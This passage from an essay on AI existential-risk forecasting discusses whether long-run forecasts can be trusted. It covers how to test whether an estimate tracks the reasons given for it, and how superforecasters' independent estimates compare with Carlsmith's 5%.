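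Even then, people who forecast well over short periods may not do so over long ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether they do. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the answers will at least show whether people who were accurate over eight years make different long-run estimates from those who were accurate over two or three.

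### Changes in other beliefs

Entrants who pay attention to evidence should change their minds about other aspects of AI, as many people do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's effect on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Of those who answered both times, 26% moved by more than one level on a ten-level scale, with 15% moving upward and 11% downward.

These changes let us check whether a person's estimate depends on the reasons they give for it. Suppose that on joining, Mia says her estimate would be 45% if AI progress is rapid and 20% if it is slow, and she gives rapid progress a 60% chance, so her overall estimate is 35%. Three years later she gives rapid progress only a 20% chance. If nothing else has changed, her estimate should now be 25%. If she still says 35%, she may have learned something that makes AI seem more dangerous at any speed, and she should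 be able to say what it is. If she can't, her estimate probably never depended much on the speed of progress, and she may be stuck at 35%.

This test is also fair to people whose estimates stay the same for good reasons. An entrant passes if her beliefs about progress, regulation and safety methods have all changed in ways that cancel out. She also passes if she has not changed her mind about anything in three years, but that is a reason to doubt that she has learned much.

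### Asking newcomers

The remaining approach is to have people who did not choose the field assess the same evidence and make their own estimates. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report did roughly this, first writing reviews and forecasts alone, then discussing them on a shared platform and updating them. The forecasts made alone are more useful here, because a group can develop shared errors as easily as the field can.

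Their 1% is a fifth of Carlsmith's 5%, but the figure depends heavily on the method. Multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives about 0.2%. Asked separately, they gave a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and a 40% chance that it does, which imply at least 2.4%. The later date explains some of that difference, but estimates from newcomers are clearly noisy as well.

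Newcomers' low estimates may also rest on little engagement with the arguments. Carlsmith had taken the 2022 tournament as evidence that superforecasters stay less worried even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant replied that most superforecasters in the tournament had not done so, and that in their own group "barely any arguing happened". If newcomers haven't understood the arguments, their low estimates show only that they are unfamiliar with them.

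A stronger test would be to pay randomly chosen engineers, economists and forecasters to study AI risk for several hundred hours, with reading lists from both sides and no contact with people in the field. If their estimates ended up near 35%, entrants who had stayed there would seem to be right. If they ended up near 5%, entrants would seem to have held on to estimates that were too high, unless the recruits had started with a shared mistake. To find out, researchers could ask both groups to predict the results of safety experiments that have not been run.
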